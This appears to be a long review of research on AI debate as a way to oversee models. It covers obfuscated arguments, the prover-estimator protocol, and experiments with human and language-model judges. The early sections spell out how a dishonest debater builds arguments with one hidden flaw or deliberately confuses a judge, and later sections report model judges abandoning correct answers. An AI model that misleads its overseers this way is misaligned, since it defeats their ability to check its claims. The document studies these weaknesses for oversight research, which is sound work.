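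Barnes and colleagues didn't expect the factoring trick to fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors, so failing to find the false range proves little. But the same kind of argument works for other subjects. To defend a false claim *F*, the dishonest debater picks a statement *A* that seems about 50% likely to be true and asserts

$$A \quad\text{and}\quad A\Rightarrow F.$$

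Because *F* is false, exactly one of these is false. If *A* is true, the implication fails, and if *A* is false, the first claim fails. An opponent who doesn't know whether *A* is true can't tell which to attack. The dishonest debater can then defend *A* with another uncertain statement *B*, by asserting

$$B\Rightarrow A \quad\text{and}\quad (B\Rightarrow A)\Rightarrow A.$$

If *A* is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, depending on *B*. Splitting *A* ⇒ *F* in the same way gives four claims with one error among them. After five levels of splitting there are 32 claims and still only one error, so a debater who picks a claim at random has about a 3% chance of finding the error.

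The OpenAI team says it could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question it had been studying, including puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of these arguments, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and the only obvious way to find it was to read every step. Debaters also used such arguments in ordinary free-text debates, though a dishonest debater there has easier tactics, such as changing the subject.

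### Why the judge cannot reject every long argument

Suppose an argument has 20 steps, one of them is wrong, and the debate leaves time to examine three. If nobody knows where the flaw is, the chance of finding it is 3/20, or 15%. For a 95% chance, they would have to examine 19 steps. When *f* of the *n* steps are wrong and there is time to check *m*, the chance of finding at least one error is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-f}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}.$$

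If five of an argument's 20 steps are wrong, checking three at random finds an error about 60% of the time. If only one step is wrong, the chance falls to 15%, so a false argument is hardest to expose when it contains a single mistake.

Finding no error tells the judge very little. Say the judge gives equal odds to two possibilities, that all 20 steps are right or that exactly one is wrong. After three randomly chosen steps turn out to be right, the probability that the argument contains an error is

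$$\frac{0.5\times 0.85}{0.5\times 0.85+0.5\times 1}\approx 46\%.$$

The judge could reject any argument too long to check, but true answers sometimes need long arguments. An expert may reach the right answer through a compact concept or an intuition built up over many similar problems. To convince a layperson, the expert has to spell out every inference behind that shortcut, and a mistake in any of them could undermine the whole case.

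A judge has trouble telling a sound, complicated argument from an obfuscated one. In both cases, one debater says the argument is probably sound, and the other says it probably contains a mistake but can't point to one. Checking individual steps may not help, because nearly every step of an obfuscated argument is right too. If the judge accepts arguments that nobody can fault, a debater can win with an obfuscated one. If the judge rejects them whenever the opponent objects, a dishonest debater can defeat a long true argument by saying "there must be an error somewhere".

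The honest debater can argue that the opponent's approach is suspicious. This works for factoring, but Barnes and colleagues doubt that it works in general. The honest debater's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems and noticed that some approaches become messy. A judge without that experience cannot check the suspicion step by step.

### Why obfuscation was not a significant problem in New York

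Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates, probably in large part because the judge could ask for clarification and an honest debater could look up a doubtful claim in the story. In the physics puzzles, by contrast, the disputed step might be an inference that neither debater could settle.

The experiments also had different aims. The OpenAI team ran a small number of debates on deliberately tricky questions to find the limits of the method, while the New York team tested whether debate helped judges on a more realistic task. The New York debaters may have won or lost by simpler means before trying an obfuscated argument. On questions that are harder or draw on far more evidence than one story, looking up each doubtful claim could become too slow to protect the honest side. The New York researchers recommend watching for obfuscation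 in such debates.

### Leaving debates undecided

A judge who can't tell whether a long argument is sound can report a probability near 50% instead of choosing a winner. Michael and colleagues hope this will at least keep judges from confidently believing the wrong answer, but it works only if judges know when they are unsure. In the New York human debates, judgments made with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for all judgments. Even if judges had decided only the debates where they were that confident, the false answer would still have won about one in eight of them.

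London's judges were better at recognizing their own uncertainty. In static debates, excluding judgments made with less than 75% confidence raised accuracy to 94% and kept 65% of the questions. In the two-turn experiment, the stronger incentive to abstain reduced wrong decisions by 7.4 percentage points among judges who read the arguments, but it also reduced correct decisions by 7.5 points.

Leaving a debate undecided prevents a false answer from winning, but the user gets no answer. It also gives a dishonest debater with a weak case a reason to confuse the judge. Under New York's scoring rule, a debater who ends with a credence of 5% scores about −4.3, while a stalemate at 50% scores −1.

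Michael and colleagues describe a stricter fallback, in which the judge decides only when one side has given positive proof. The judge then can't treat an opponent's failure to refute a claim as proof of it. This loses part of debate's advantage, because the original proposal relies on the judge accepting claims that a capable opponent doesn't refute.

### Checking a few claims independently

The judge could also check some claims without relying on the debaters. In 2026, a contributor to an online forum tested this with language models. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, then generated 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the descriptions, debated each question three times (318 debates in total). The judge saw only the debate, but could ask another copy of the model whether the description supported a claim.

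The table shows how often the false answer won for each number of checks. One judge was the same model as the debaters, and the other was Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model.

| Checks allowed | Llama 3.3 70B judge | Llama 3 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% (39 debates only) | – |

With two checks, the larger judge's false wins rose from six to 30. The smaller judge's rose from 59 to 83, but this difference is less certain because the debates covered only 106 separate questions. The result for 20 checks is also weak evidence of an improvement, because a judge who errs 5% of the time would judge 39 debates without a mistake about one time in seven.

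The contributor read the debates that the judges got right without checks but wrong with them. In roughly 60% of the larger judge's cases, the checking model rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty without dispute. The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, and the checking model answered no. A more careful checking model might avoid such errors.

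In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, it confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's whole argument. This is the same mistake as accepting a 20-step argument because one step is right. The experiment shows that limited checking can make a judge worse when the judge infers too much from the result. It can't show how common the problem is, because it used a single set of invented worlds and models that were already weak for 2026.

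### Dividing the argument or writing it out in full

Recursive debate divides an argument into parts and continues with only one of them, as in the prime-counting example. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, then traces the error to a library. The judge only has to check which version of the library the program uses, not the whole program. This works because the reviewer knows where to look. If neither model can locate the fault, the reviewer has to guess which part to pursue.

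The debaters could instead write out the whole argument, so that a judge or a trained checker could inspect every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that an earlier protocol of this kind lets an efficient honest debater win. But in the programming example, the first model would need to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. That removes much of the reason for a debate, which is to settle a large argument by examining a small part of it.

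### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol that requires the debater who makes the argument to show where the opponent's doubts are wrong. The prover, Alice, divides her answer into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, assigns probabilities to them, including the chance that several are true together. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They divide that subclaim in the same way, and repeat this until they reach one the judge can check.

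Alice earns points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and Bob loses the same number. In the middle rounds, the protocol compares Bob's earlier estimate for a claim with the one implied by his estimates for its parts. In the last round, it compares his estimate with the judge's answer. Bob can therefore win without finding Alice's mistake, as long as she can't find an error in his probabilities.

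In the 20-step argument with one unknown flaw, Bob can give each step a 95% chance of being true and say that exactly one of them is false. The conclusion, which needs all 20, then has a probability of zero. Suppose Alice picks a step at random and says that Bob has rated it too low. If the judge can check that step, her expected reward is

$$\frac{19}{20}(1-0.95)+\frac{1}{20}(0-0.95)=0.$$

But Bob can give the same probabilities when all 20 steps are true. Alice can then pick any step and win, but she gains only 0.05, because Bob was off by only five percentage points. He has rejected a true conclusion at very little cost. To prevent this, the guarantee for an honest prover requires a stable argument, in which small errors about the parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then the conclusion must satisfy

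$$P(\text{conclusion wrong})\leq \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

where a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. For a chain of 20 steps that all have to be true, $\rho$ is 20. Evidence from many sources can be more stable. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of those 40 would have to be wrong before the favourable studies lost their majority, so each one would need a 25% chance of being wrong to make that certain. In this case $\rho$ is 4.

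The protocol has two mathematical guarantees. First, an honest prover earns a positive reward on average, however powerful the estimator is, if the prover can answer every subclaim and has a stable way to divide the argument. Second, for a dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward close to what its correct answers alone would earn, even when the argument is unstable or obfuscated. This estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. If the conditions of the first guarantee hold for nearly all questions, training that reaches the right equilibrium produces a prover that is nearly always correct.

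"Moderately more" assumes that Alice presents only a few subclaims at a time. The bound on Bob's computing needs contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims, about 33,000 for five, and roughly a billion billion for 20. Longer arguments therefore need several rounds of division. With *d* rounds, training needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to get a useful signal, compared with $q^d$ if Bob chose subclaims at random in an ordinary recursive debate. If every step is essential, $\rho$ equals *q* and the protocol doesn't reduce the number of debates needed.

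The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three further authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version dates from July 2026. The corrected guarantees still hold only on average over many questions, not in each debate. They also show only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof uses the true answers to construct one, so training would have to find it another way. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether language models can learn these roles.

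If Alice has a true argument but can't divide it in a stable way, the protocol rejects it. The researchers consider this the safer error, because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of that kind. But in an experiment where Alice defends the marked answer, the rejection would count as a false win. Mathematical proofs are especially vulnerable, since one wrong step can invalidate the result. The researchers suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematics and using prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many separate pieces of evidence.

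## Human judges who stop early or follow intuition and style

An honest debater can have a short, well-supported argument and still lose because the judge overlooks it or decides before hearing the replies. Michael and colleagues tagged the errors in their 24 lost debates, and more than half of the tags concern the judge.

### One round on *The Avenger*

The New York team published a debate about *The Avenger* to illustrate early stopping. The narrator, Robert, is a superhuman being of logic whom scientists created to fight alien invaders. In the opening scene, he has killed Peter Karson, one of those scientists. The question is what we can understand about this scene by the end of the passage. The answer marked correct is that Robert feels emotional about the killing despite his logic and is at odds with himself. The false answer is that cold logic has won him over completely.

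The honest debater quoted two lines from the opening, one about an emptiness and one about a tear on Robert's cheek. The dishonest debater quoted a later speech in which Robert calls himself "a being of logic", and pieced together fragments in which he says he doesn't comprehend hate, fear, joy and love. The judge moved from even odds to 70% for the false answer and ended the debate. The judge said the honest debater relied on early information and had a weak argument. They added that they wouldn't normally decide in the first round but expected no follow-up.

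The question was about the opening scene, so it made sense to quote early information. The dishonest debater had also told the judge that the story jumps back in time after the opening. By that account, Robert's speech about logic comes before the killing and the tear comes after it. The honest debater could have pointed this out in a second round. In the debate about Pashkov and the Cubans, the judge had also given more weight to evidence from later in the text, and in that case the later evidence supported the correct answer.

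Michael and colleagues call the *Avenger* verdict highly confident and miscalibrated. That seems harsh for a credence of 70%, because a perfectly calibrated judge is wrong in three out of ten such verdicts. The judge's clearer mistake was stopping while still so unsure, when another round would have had little downside.

### What another round is worth

The New York judges' score used the same logarithm as the debaters', with a penalty for each extra round:

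$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the judge's final credence in the marked answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The logarithm is zero for a judge who is certain and right, and falls steeply for one who is confident and wrong. Leaving aside the penalty for continuing, the *Avenger* judge scored −1.74. If the other answer had been the marked one, the score would have been −0.51. A calibrated judge who stops at 70% can therefore expect

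$$0.7\log_2 0.7+0.3\log_2 0.3\approx -0.88.$$

The same calculation for a judge at 74% gives −0.83, so another round is worth its penalty of 0.05 if the judge can expect to end up, on average, about as well informed as someone at 74%. A calibrated judge can't predict which way new evidence will point, so they shouldn't expect the round to make them more confident in the answer they already favour. For example, a round that is equally likely to move the judge down to 58% or up to 82% is just worth taking.

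For a judge at 50%, the equivalent figure is about 63%, and for a judge at 90%, it is about 91.5%. The researchers chose the penalty with the second case in mind, because they wanted judges to continue until they were either very confident or quite sure that another round wouldn't help. An average round of human debate gave judges 0.09 bits of information, nearly twice the penalty. But that average includes first rounds, and judges presumably continued mainly when they expected to learn something.

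Michael and colleagues suspect that judges stopped anyway because another round took time and effort, which the scoring rule didn't count. Judges earned an hourly wage, and their score only affected their place on a leaderboard. If a judge at 70% considered the extra trouble as bad as losing a further 0.1 points, another round would be worthwhile only if it left them as well informed as someone at about 80%.

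Waiting between turns was probably one reason judges stopped early. Participants could log in and take their turns at any time, although the team also set aside hours each week for debating. In the Pashkov debate, the judge apologised in the second round for a mistake made "last week". The judge of *The Princess and the Physicist* ended that debate partly because it had taken too long.

### Making judges wait

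The New York team suggests requiring at least one more round after the first, and another whenever the judge changes sides. Alternatively, judges could receive a larger reward for being right. The team attributed six lost debates to the judge stopping after one round, and two to the judge changing sides and stopping at once. If a further round had led the judge to the right answer in all eight, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%.

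In *Jupiter's Joke*, for example, the judge turned against the honest debater and ended the debate at once, so the debater couldn't answer the charge of having lied twice.

But a judge can follow the proposed rule and still be wrong. In *Stalemate in Space*, the judge took another round after the first and after each change of side, and still ended up 99% confident in the false answer.

It is also unclear how often judges stop after one round and get the answer right. The researchers published a random sample of five New York debates, and one of them ended this way. The judge had to decide which feeling McCray, a prisoner in *The Five Hells of Orion*, and his alien captor both have at least once. The judge reasoned that McCray wouldn't be excited to be in a cell and chose "alarm" over "excitement" with 99% confidence.

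That answer was marked correct, but the reasoning was weak because the question covered the whole story and the dishonest debater had promised more evidence in the next round. If many correct verdicts come this quickly, stopping early may be less harmful than it appears from the six tags.

Letting the debaters decide when to stop doesn't solve the problem. In the New York team's pilot debates, which continued until both debaters agreed to end, the debates often finished too soon because honest debaters overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who hadn't read the story. Early stopping was one reason Khan and colleagues fixed the length of their debates.

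A judge can also follow a similar rule voluntarily. In the New York consultancy about convicts with altered bodies, the judge reached 90% for the marked answer, explained why, and asked whether the consultant had a reply. The judge ended the session only after the consultant replied without addressing those reasons.

### Missed arguments, false intuitions and misread questions

The most common judge error in New York was missing a clear argument by the honest debater, which happened in nine of the 24 lost debates. The researchers don't say which error tags they gave the debate on *Jupiter's Joke*, but its judge's confusion about the story fits this pattern. After the second round, the judge summarized the story as Casey having to retrieve emeralds that had ended up on Jupiter, although both debaters had just said he was taking them there to trade. The dishonest debater corrected the summary,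 but a judge who misunderstands the plot this badly is poorly placed to tell which debater is honest.

To help the New York judges keep track, the screen already listed the quotes beside the transcript, in the order they appear in the story. Michael and colleagues suggest better training, a better interface or assistance from an AI system. Training might help, because skill varied a lot between judges. Those in the top half were each right in at least 90% of their human debates. But Khan and colleagues had trained and screened their judges, and still attributed a quarter of the wrong debate judgments to inattention.

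In seven of the lost New York debates, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held. The judges rarely started with a strong opinion about the question, since 97% of the debates began with credences between 35% and 65%. Their intuitions must usually have come from more general ideas about how people behave or how stories work. The *Five Hells* judge relied on such an idea, and would have been wrong if McCray had been excited at some point in the story and never alarmed.

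False intuition was much rarer in London, where it affected 5% of wrong debate judgments, or about three. The team's screening and the London judges' reliance on quotes may explain some of the difference.

Four of the lost New York debates involved a judge who misread the question. The *Avenger* judge seems to have made the same kind of mistake when complaining about early information, perhaps by taking "by the end of the passage" to mean that the evidence should come from the end. The researchers present that debate only as an example of stopping too soon. A debater can easily correct such a misunderstanding if the judge writes down the reasoning and lets the debate continue.

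### Whether judges reward confidence over substance

The New York team attributed few of the 24 lost debates to style, which suggests that judges don't generally prefer the more confident speaker to the one with better evidence. The team tagged three debates because the judge decided on superficial behaviour and two because rhetoric and style persuaded the judge. The two tags may overlap, so they cover between three and five debates. Five would be 21% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 40%.

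The London table has no tag for style. The team may have seen no clear cases, or may have recorded them under another heading. Khan and colleagues tested one superficial influence, the order of the answers. In debates, it had little effect on human judges' verdicts but a larger effect on those of some model judges.

Some of the New York judges openly resisted a confident tone. In *Cosmic Yo-Yo*, the dishonest debater called it "abundantly clear" that Starre's grandfather had bought the asteroid. The judge replied that without evidence it was not abundantly clear.

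The judge of *The Princess and the Physicist* was less careful. The judge said they voted against a debater because of annoying emojis, even though that debater might be the honest one. The debater was actually the dishonest one, who had given up, so the verdict was correct and the error table doesn't include the reasoning behind it.

The tags could also miss the influence of style in lost debates, because a judge swayed by a confident tone may sincerely report that the evidence was decisive. The error might then appear in the table as a missed argument or a false intuition.

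Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on the university's debate team, and the participants both debated and judged, so the judges knew the tricks from having debated themselves. The tags suggest that style was a minor cause of false wins among them, but it could matter more to judges without that experience.

### How well judges know when they are right

A well-calibrated judge is right about as often as their confidence implies, for example about 70% of the time when they report 70% confidence. To measure calibration, Michael and colleagues grouped final verdicts by confidence into bands of ten percentage points and compared the judges' confidence with their accuracy in each band. The average gap was 11 percentage points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies.

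In human debates, judges were generally underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it. The scoring rule makes overconfidence expensive. If a judge reports 99% but is right only 88% of the time, the actual accuracy of verdicts with at least 95% confidence, the average score before penalties is

$$0.88\log_2 0.99+0.12\log_2 0.01\approx -0.81.$$

Reporting 88% would give −0.53, a difference as large as the penalty for five or six extra rounds. The judges could see on screen what they would score if each answer was correct, and after every debate they learned which answer was marked correct. Still, four of the five randomly sampled human debates ended with the judge at 99%. All four verdicts were right, but the overall figures suggest that judges reported such high confidence too often.

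Overconfidence also encourages judges to stop early. A judge who believes they have a 99% chance of being right can expect to gain at most 0.08 points from any amount of further debate, which is barely enough to offset the penalty for one round. If their true chance is 88%, they can expect to gain as much as 0.53 points. Stopping can therefore be sensible given the judge's stated confidence, even though that confidence is too high.

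London's human judges tended to be underconfident instead. The form they used may have contributed, because it capped confidence at 95%. Their uncertainty was still informative. In static debates, about two-thirds of the wrong verdicts were among the 35% that judges gave with less than 75% confidence. But roughly 77% of those low-confidence verdicts were right, so a supervisor who discarded them all would reject many correct answers.

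### Judges who already have an opinion

Because the New York and London debates were about fictional stories, the judges had little reason to care which answer was true. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested people with existing views on a disputed subject, COVID-19. From 650 candidates, the researchers selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether specific claims were true. One claim, which someone who strongly believes in masks could easily get wrong, was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

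The 121 claims came from a dataset of claims that experts had checked against scientific journal articles. Participants first answered true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then took part in three rounds of either debate or consultancy, with GPT-4o as the debater or consultant, and could ask questions in each round. Finally, they answered again and explained their decision. Each protocol had 448 sessions, and sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average.

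| Judges' accuracy | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. These figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The mainstream figure is larger because consultancy made those judges 7.5 points less accurate but made sceptical judges somewhat more accurate. The 4.7-point difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

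Before the debates, the two groups were also almost equally accurate. A person's general outlook on COVID-19 was therefore a poor predictor of whether they would be right about a particular claim, and the sceptical group wasn't simply misinformed.

Debate moved some judges away from the truth. The following counts come from the published percentages.

| Debate sessions | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
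| Right before and after | 129 | 111 |
| Wrong before, right after | 36 | 38 |
| Right before, wrong after | 20 | 23 |
| Wrong before and after | 47 | 44 |
| Total | 232 | 216 |

In debate, mainstream judges switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 8.6% of sessions, and sceptical judges did so in about 10.6%. In consultancy, mainstream judges did so in 22.9% of sessions. Having an opponent therefore protected mainstream judges from many of these harmful switches. The sceptical judges' answers changed in broadly similar ways under the two protocols.

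The reversals explain only a minority of the false wins. Judges ended 134 debates with the wrong answer, and in 91 of them (about two thirds) they had started with it. Judges in New York usually began near 50%, so the dishonest debater had to persuade them of something new, but in most of the false wins about COVID-19 the judge only had to keep their initial view.

More confident judges were harder to correct. When judges began with the wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those whose initial confidence was below 40, half of those between 40 and 70, and a third of those above 70. Confidence made less difference among judges who began with the right answer. Debate led 11.8% of the least confident to the wrong answer, 20.2% of the middle group and 13.1% of the most confident.

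Emotional persuasion probably had little to do with these results. The researchers had two language models identify the persuasion strategies in the sessions, and both found conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the debates. Attempts to build rapport, evoke empathy or tell stories were rare. Judges were still overconfident after the debates, especially when they rated their confidence above 80.

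## Language-model judges who abandon the right answer

Like some of the people in the COVID-19 debates, a language model that judges a debate can favour the right answer beforehand and the wrong one afterwards. Such a switch is a belief reversal, and reversals also happen in the other direction. Accuracy after the debate doesn't show how many there were of each. In this table of invented numbers, two judges each read 100 debates:

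| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 68 | 50 |
| Wrong before, right after | 7 | 25 |
| Right before, wrong after | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong before and after | 23 | 5 |
| Accuracy before → after | 70% → 75% | 70% → 75% |

Both judges gain five percentage points, and each picks the false answer in 25 debates. But Judge A already favoured the false answer in 23 of those debates, whereas Judge B gave up the right answer in 20.

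Whether debate raises accuracy also depends on where the judge starts. Suppose a judge abandons a share $h$ of its right answers and corrects a share $c$ of its wrong ones. If its accuracy before the debate is $a$, its accuracy afterwards is

$$a'=a(1-h)+(1-a)c,$$

which is an improvement only if $a<c/(c+h)$. A judge who abandons one right answer in ten and corrects three wrong answers in ten gains from debate when it starts below 75% and loses when it starts above.

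### People and models on the same questions

In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues counted reversals in both directions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten for each of ten scientific or technological developments. For example, one true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false alternative is that the country funded exploratory research into such flights and concluded they weren't viable. Each development also has a true and a false general position. Someone who thinks no aircraft can reliably fly faster than sound will probably choose the false statement about the 1970s.

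Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Each person judged only one debate, and about half began with the false general position, as the team had arranged.

The models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so the team tested them in two ways. Some judges received no instruction about what to believe (the unconditioned setting). Others had a true or false general position written into their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task.

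The next table compares people with five unconditioned models, using counts calculated from the published percentages. The models read each debate in two versions, with the order of the arguments swapped.

| Judge | Judgments | Right before | Right → wrong | Wrong → right | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 38 (41%) | 4 | 19 | 53 (58%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 190 | 162 (85%) | 17 | 5 | 150 (79%) |
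| GPT-4o | 198 | 171 (86%) | 11 | 8 | 168 (85%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 196 | 180 (92%) | 11 | 10 | 179 (91%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 198 | 168 (85%) | 2 | 13 | 179 (90%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 198 | 184 (93%) | 0 | 6 | 190 (96%) |

Across the five models, the judges abandoned the right answer 41 times and adopted it 42 times. Those 41 reversals account for more than a third of the 114 debates that the false answer won. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy barely moved, yet it changed its answer 21 times.

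GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = .044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = .068). These p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the reversals. Chance would produce a split as uneven as Claude's 17 to 5 about 1.7% of the time. Correcting for the several tests run raises that figure to .068, so the fall is suggestive but doesn't meet the usual .05 threshold for significance.

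People appear to have done much better than Claude partly because they started from a lower accuracy. Both abandoned 10.5% of their right answers (4 of 38 for people and 17 of 162 for Claude). People corrected a larger share of their wrong answers, 35% against Claude's 18%, and had far more of them to correct. If people had started at 85% and reversed at the same rates, their accuracy would also have fallen, to about 81% by the formula above.

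That calculation is rough, because four reversals out of 38 are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 24%. People were also often guessing when they answered correctly, and a judge should give up a guess more easily than something they know. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. This would explain why model judges gained so much in the London experiments, where they couldn't have known the story.

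People and Claude differ more clearly in consultancy. With a single consultant, people abandoned 18 of 41 right answers (44%), so having an opponent in the debate seems to have helped them considerably in keeping right answers. Claude abandoned 22 of 162 (14%), only slightly more than in debate.

The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist checked them. A few of the judges' apparent switches to the false answer could therefore be reasonable objections to a poorly worded true one.

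### Judges with a false belief in their instructions

With a false general position in its system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement only 26 times out of 198 before the debate. It then abandoned 23 of those answers and corrected 13 of its 172 wrong ones. GPT-5.2 had gained from debate without such a prompt, but with the false position in its prompt it abandoned 28 of its 33 right answers and corrected only six of its 165 wrong ones. When the prompt contained the true position, GPT-5.2 abandoned none of its 171 right answers and corrected 26 of the remaining 27.

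The debates thus moved both models further towards whatever they had been instructed to believe. Requiring each debater to keep to a general position may have contributed, because it made it clearer which statement agreed with the judge's prompt.

It is hard to tell whether the debate persuaded these models or they were just following instructions. Carro and colleagues point out that the prompt told the judge to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise its answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge could reasonably read these instructions as contradictory. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often debate leads a model to abandon a right answer it would give on its own. They are more relevant to a judge whose instructions contain a mistaken assumption, since debate often failed to correct the resulting errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at this, correcting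 40 of its 191 wrong answers, though it also abandoned all seven of its right ones.

Adding judges didn't solve the problem for models. When the researchers grouped people in threes and gave more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 didn't improve significantly after debate under the same voting rule. If most of the copies have the same false belief in their instructions, a vote usually confirms it.

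Requiring the panel to agree made matters worse. Among three-judge panels in which most members had the true position, 174 of 188 favoured the right answer after the debate, but only 154 gave it after discussing the case. None of the panels that had been wrong switched to the right answer. However, the researchers counted a failure to agree as a wrong answer. About 16 of all 386 panels failed to agree, so some of the 20 panels that lost the right answer may have deadlocked rather than chosen the wrong one.

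### Whether there is a threshold of judge ability

The judges in these debates had to decide whom to believe about outside facts. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, with 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, the judges could check a solution themselves. Its author defended the solution, and debate added a critic.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal conclude in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online summary of their experiments, that debate helped when the judge was above a "capabilities threshold". Their full paper makes the narrower claim that the critic's advantage over the judge and the judge's readiness to check what the critic said predicted whether debate would help, while the judge's ability to solve the tasks alone did not.

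The team scored judges by macro-F1, which treats the acceptance of right solutions and the rejection of wrong ones as equally important. For each of these two classes, the score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of solutions that the judge correctly puts in the class, $FP$ the number it wrongly puts there and $FN$ the number it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 75% of solutions are right, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because it scores zero on the wrong solutions.

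| Debater and judge | Task | Tasks the judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy (macro-F1 points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
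| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers correct verdicts only. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Claude Opus assigned these labels, and no person tested their reliability. A drop from 82% to 31% is probably too large to be an artefact of the labelling, but the smaller differences deserve less weight.

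The table only weakly supports the idea of a threshold. Gemini 3 Flash could solve hardly any of the logic puzzles and still benefited, but the two kinds of task are too different for a fair comparison. Among the three programming pairings, only the one with the strongest judge benefited, which is consistent with a threshold, but three cases are too few to establish one.

A stronger judge can also gain less from debate. When a judge of the same size as the debaters read the Qwen3.5-122B transcripts, its score after debate was almost the same as the smaller judge's (0.837 against 0.833), but its score after consultancy was much higher (0.805 against 0.692). The benefit of debate over consultancy therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Judges of intermediate ability may benefit most, because they can follow a critic's objection but wouldn't have found it themselves.

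### What the model judges got wrong

One transcript shows a weak judge failing to use a correct objection. A program should print 1 when its input is zero, but it prints 4. The critic, gpt-oss-120B, pointed out that the program fails on this input, although it wrongly said the output would be 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then wrote a table of test cases that credited the program with a special rule for zero that it doesn't have. The judge accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

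In a more useful exchange about another program, the task was to construct a tree, a branching network of points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The critic said that the program accepted totals that were too small, because a tree with $n$ points always has a total of at least $2n-1$. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, worked through a tree with three points, found a total of 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and concluded that a requested total of 3 was impossible. It rejected the solution, which it had accepted without a debate.

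But checking can also lead a judge away from the right answer. In a debate about a program that sorts students into two teams, the program was correct and both debaters correctly described how it worked. The same judge said that one line would overwrite the wrong entry in a list, although the line directly above it prevents this. The judge then calculated the program's output twice, got two different wrong answers, and rejected the program, even though neither debater was arguing that it was wrong.

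Elasky and colleagues suspect that their instructions encouraged this mistake. They had told the judge to distrust the solution's author, to work through an example independently, and to reject a solution only if it could name an input on which the program fails. The judge sometimes seems to have made up such an input. When the team removed these instructions, the 35B judge's score rose by 8.2 points in consultancy but only 1.4 in debate, which halved the benefit of debate to 7.3 points. But the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because that model then wrote more of its verdicts in an unreadable format.

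Judges in these experiments generally accepted wrong solutions more often than they rejected right ones. Opus 4.5 was an exception when it saw only the solution, rejecting correct solutions in 21.0% of all cases. This fell to 0.8% when it also saw the critic's opening statement. A critic who is free to agree with a solution can therefore also keep a doubtful judge from abandoning the right answer.

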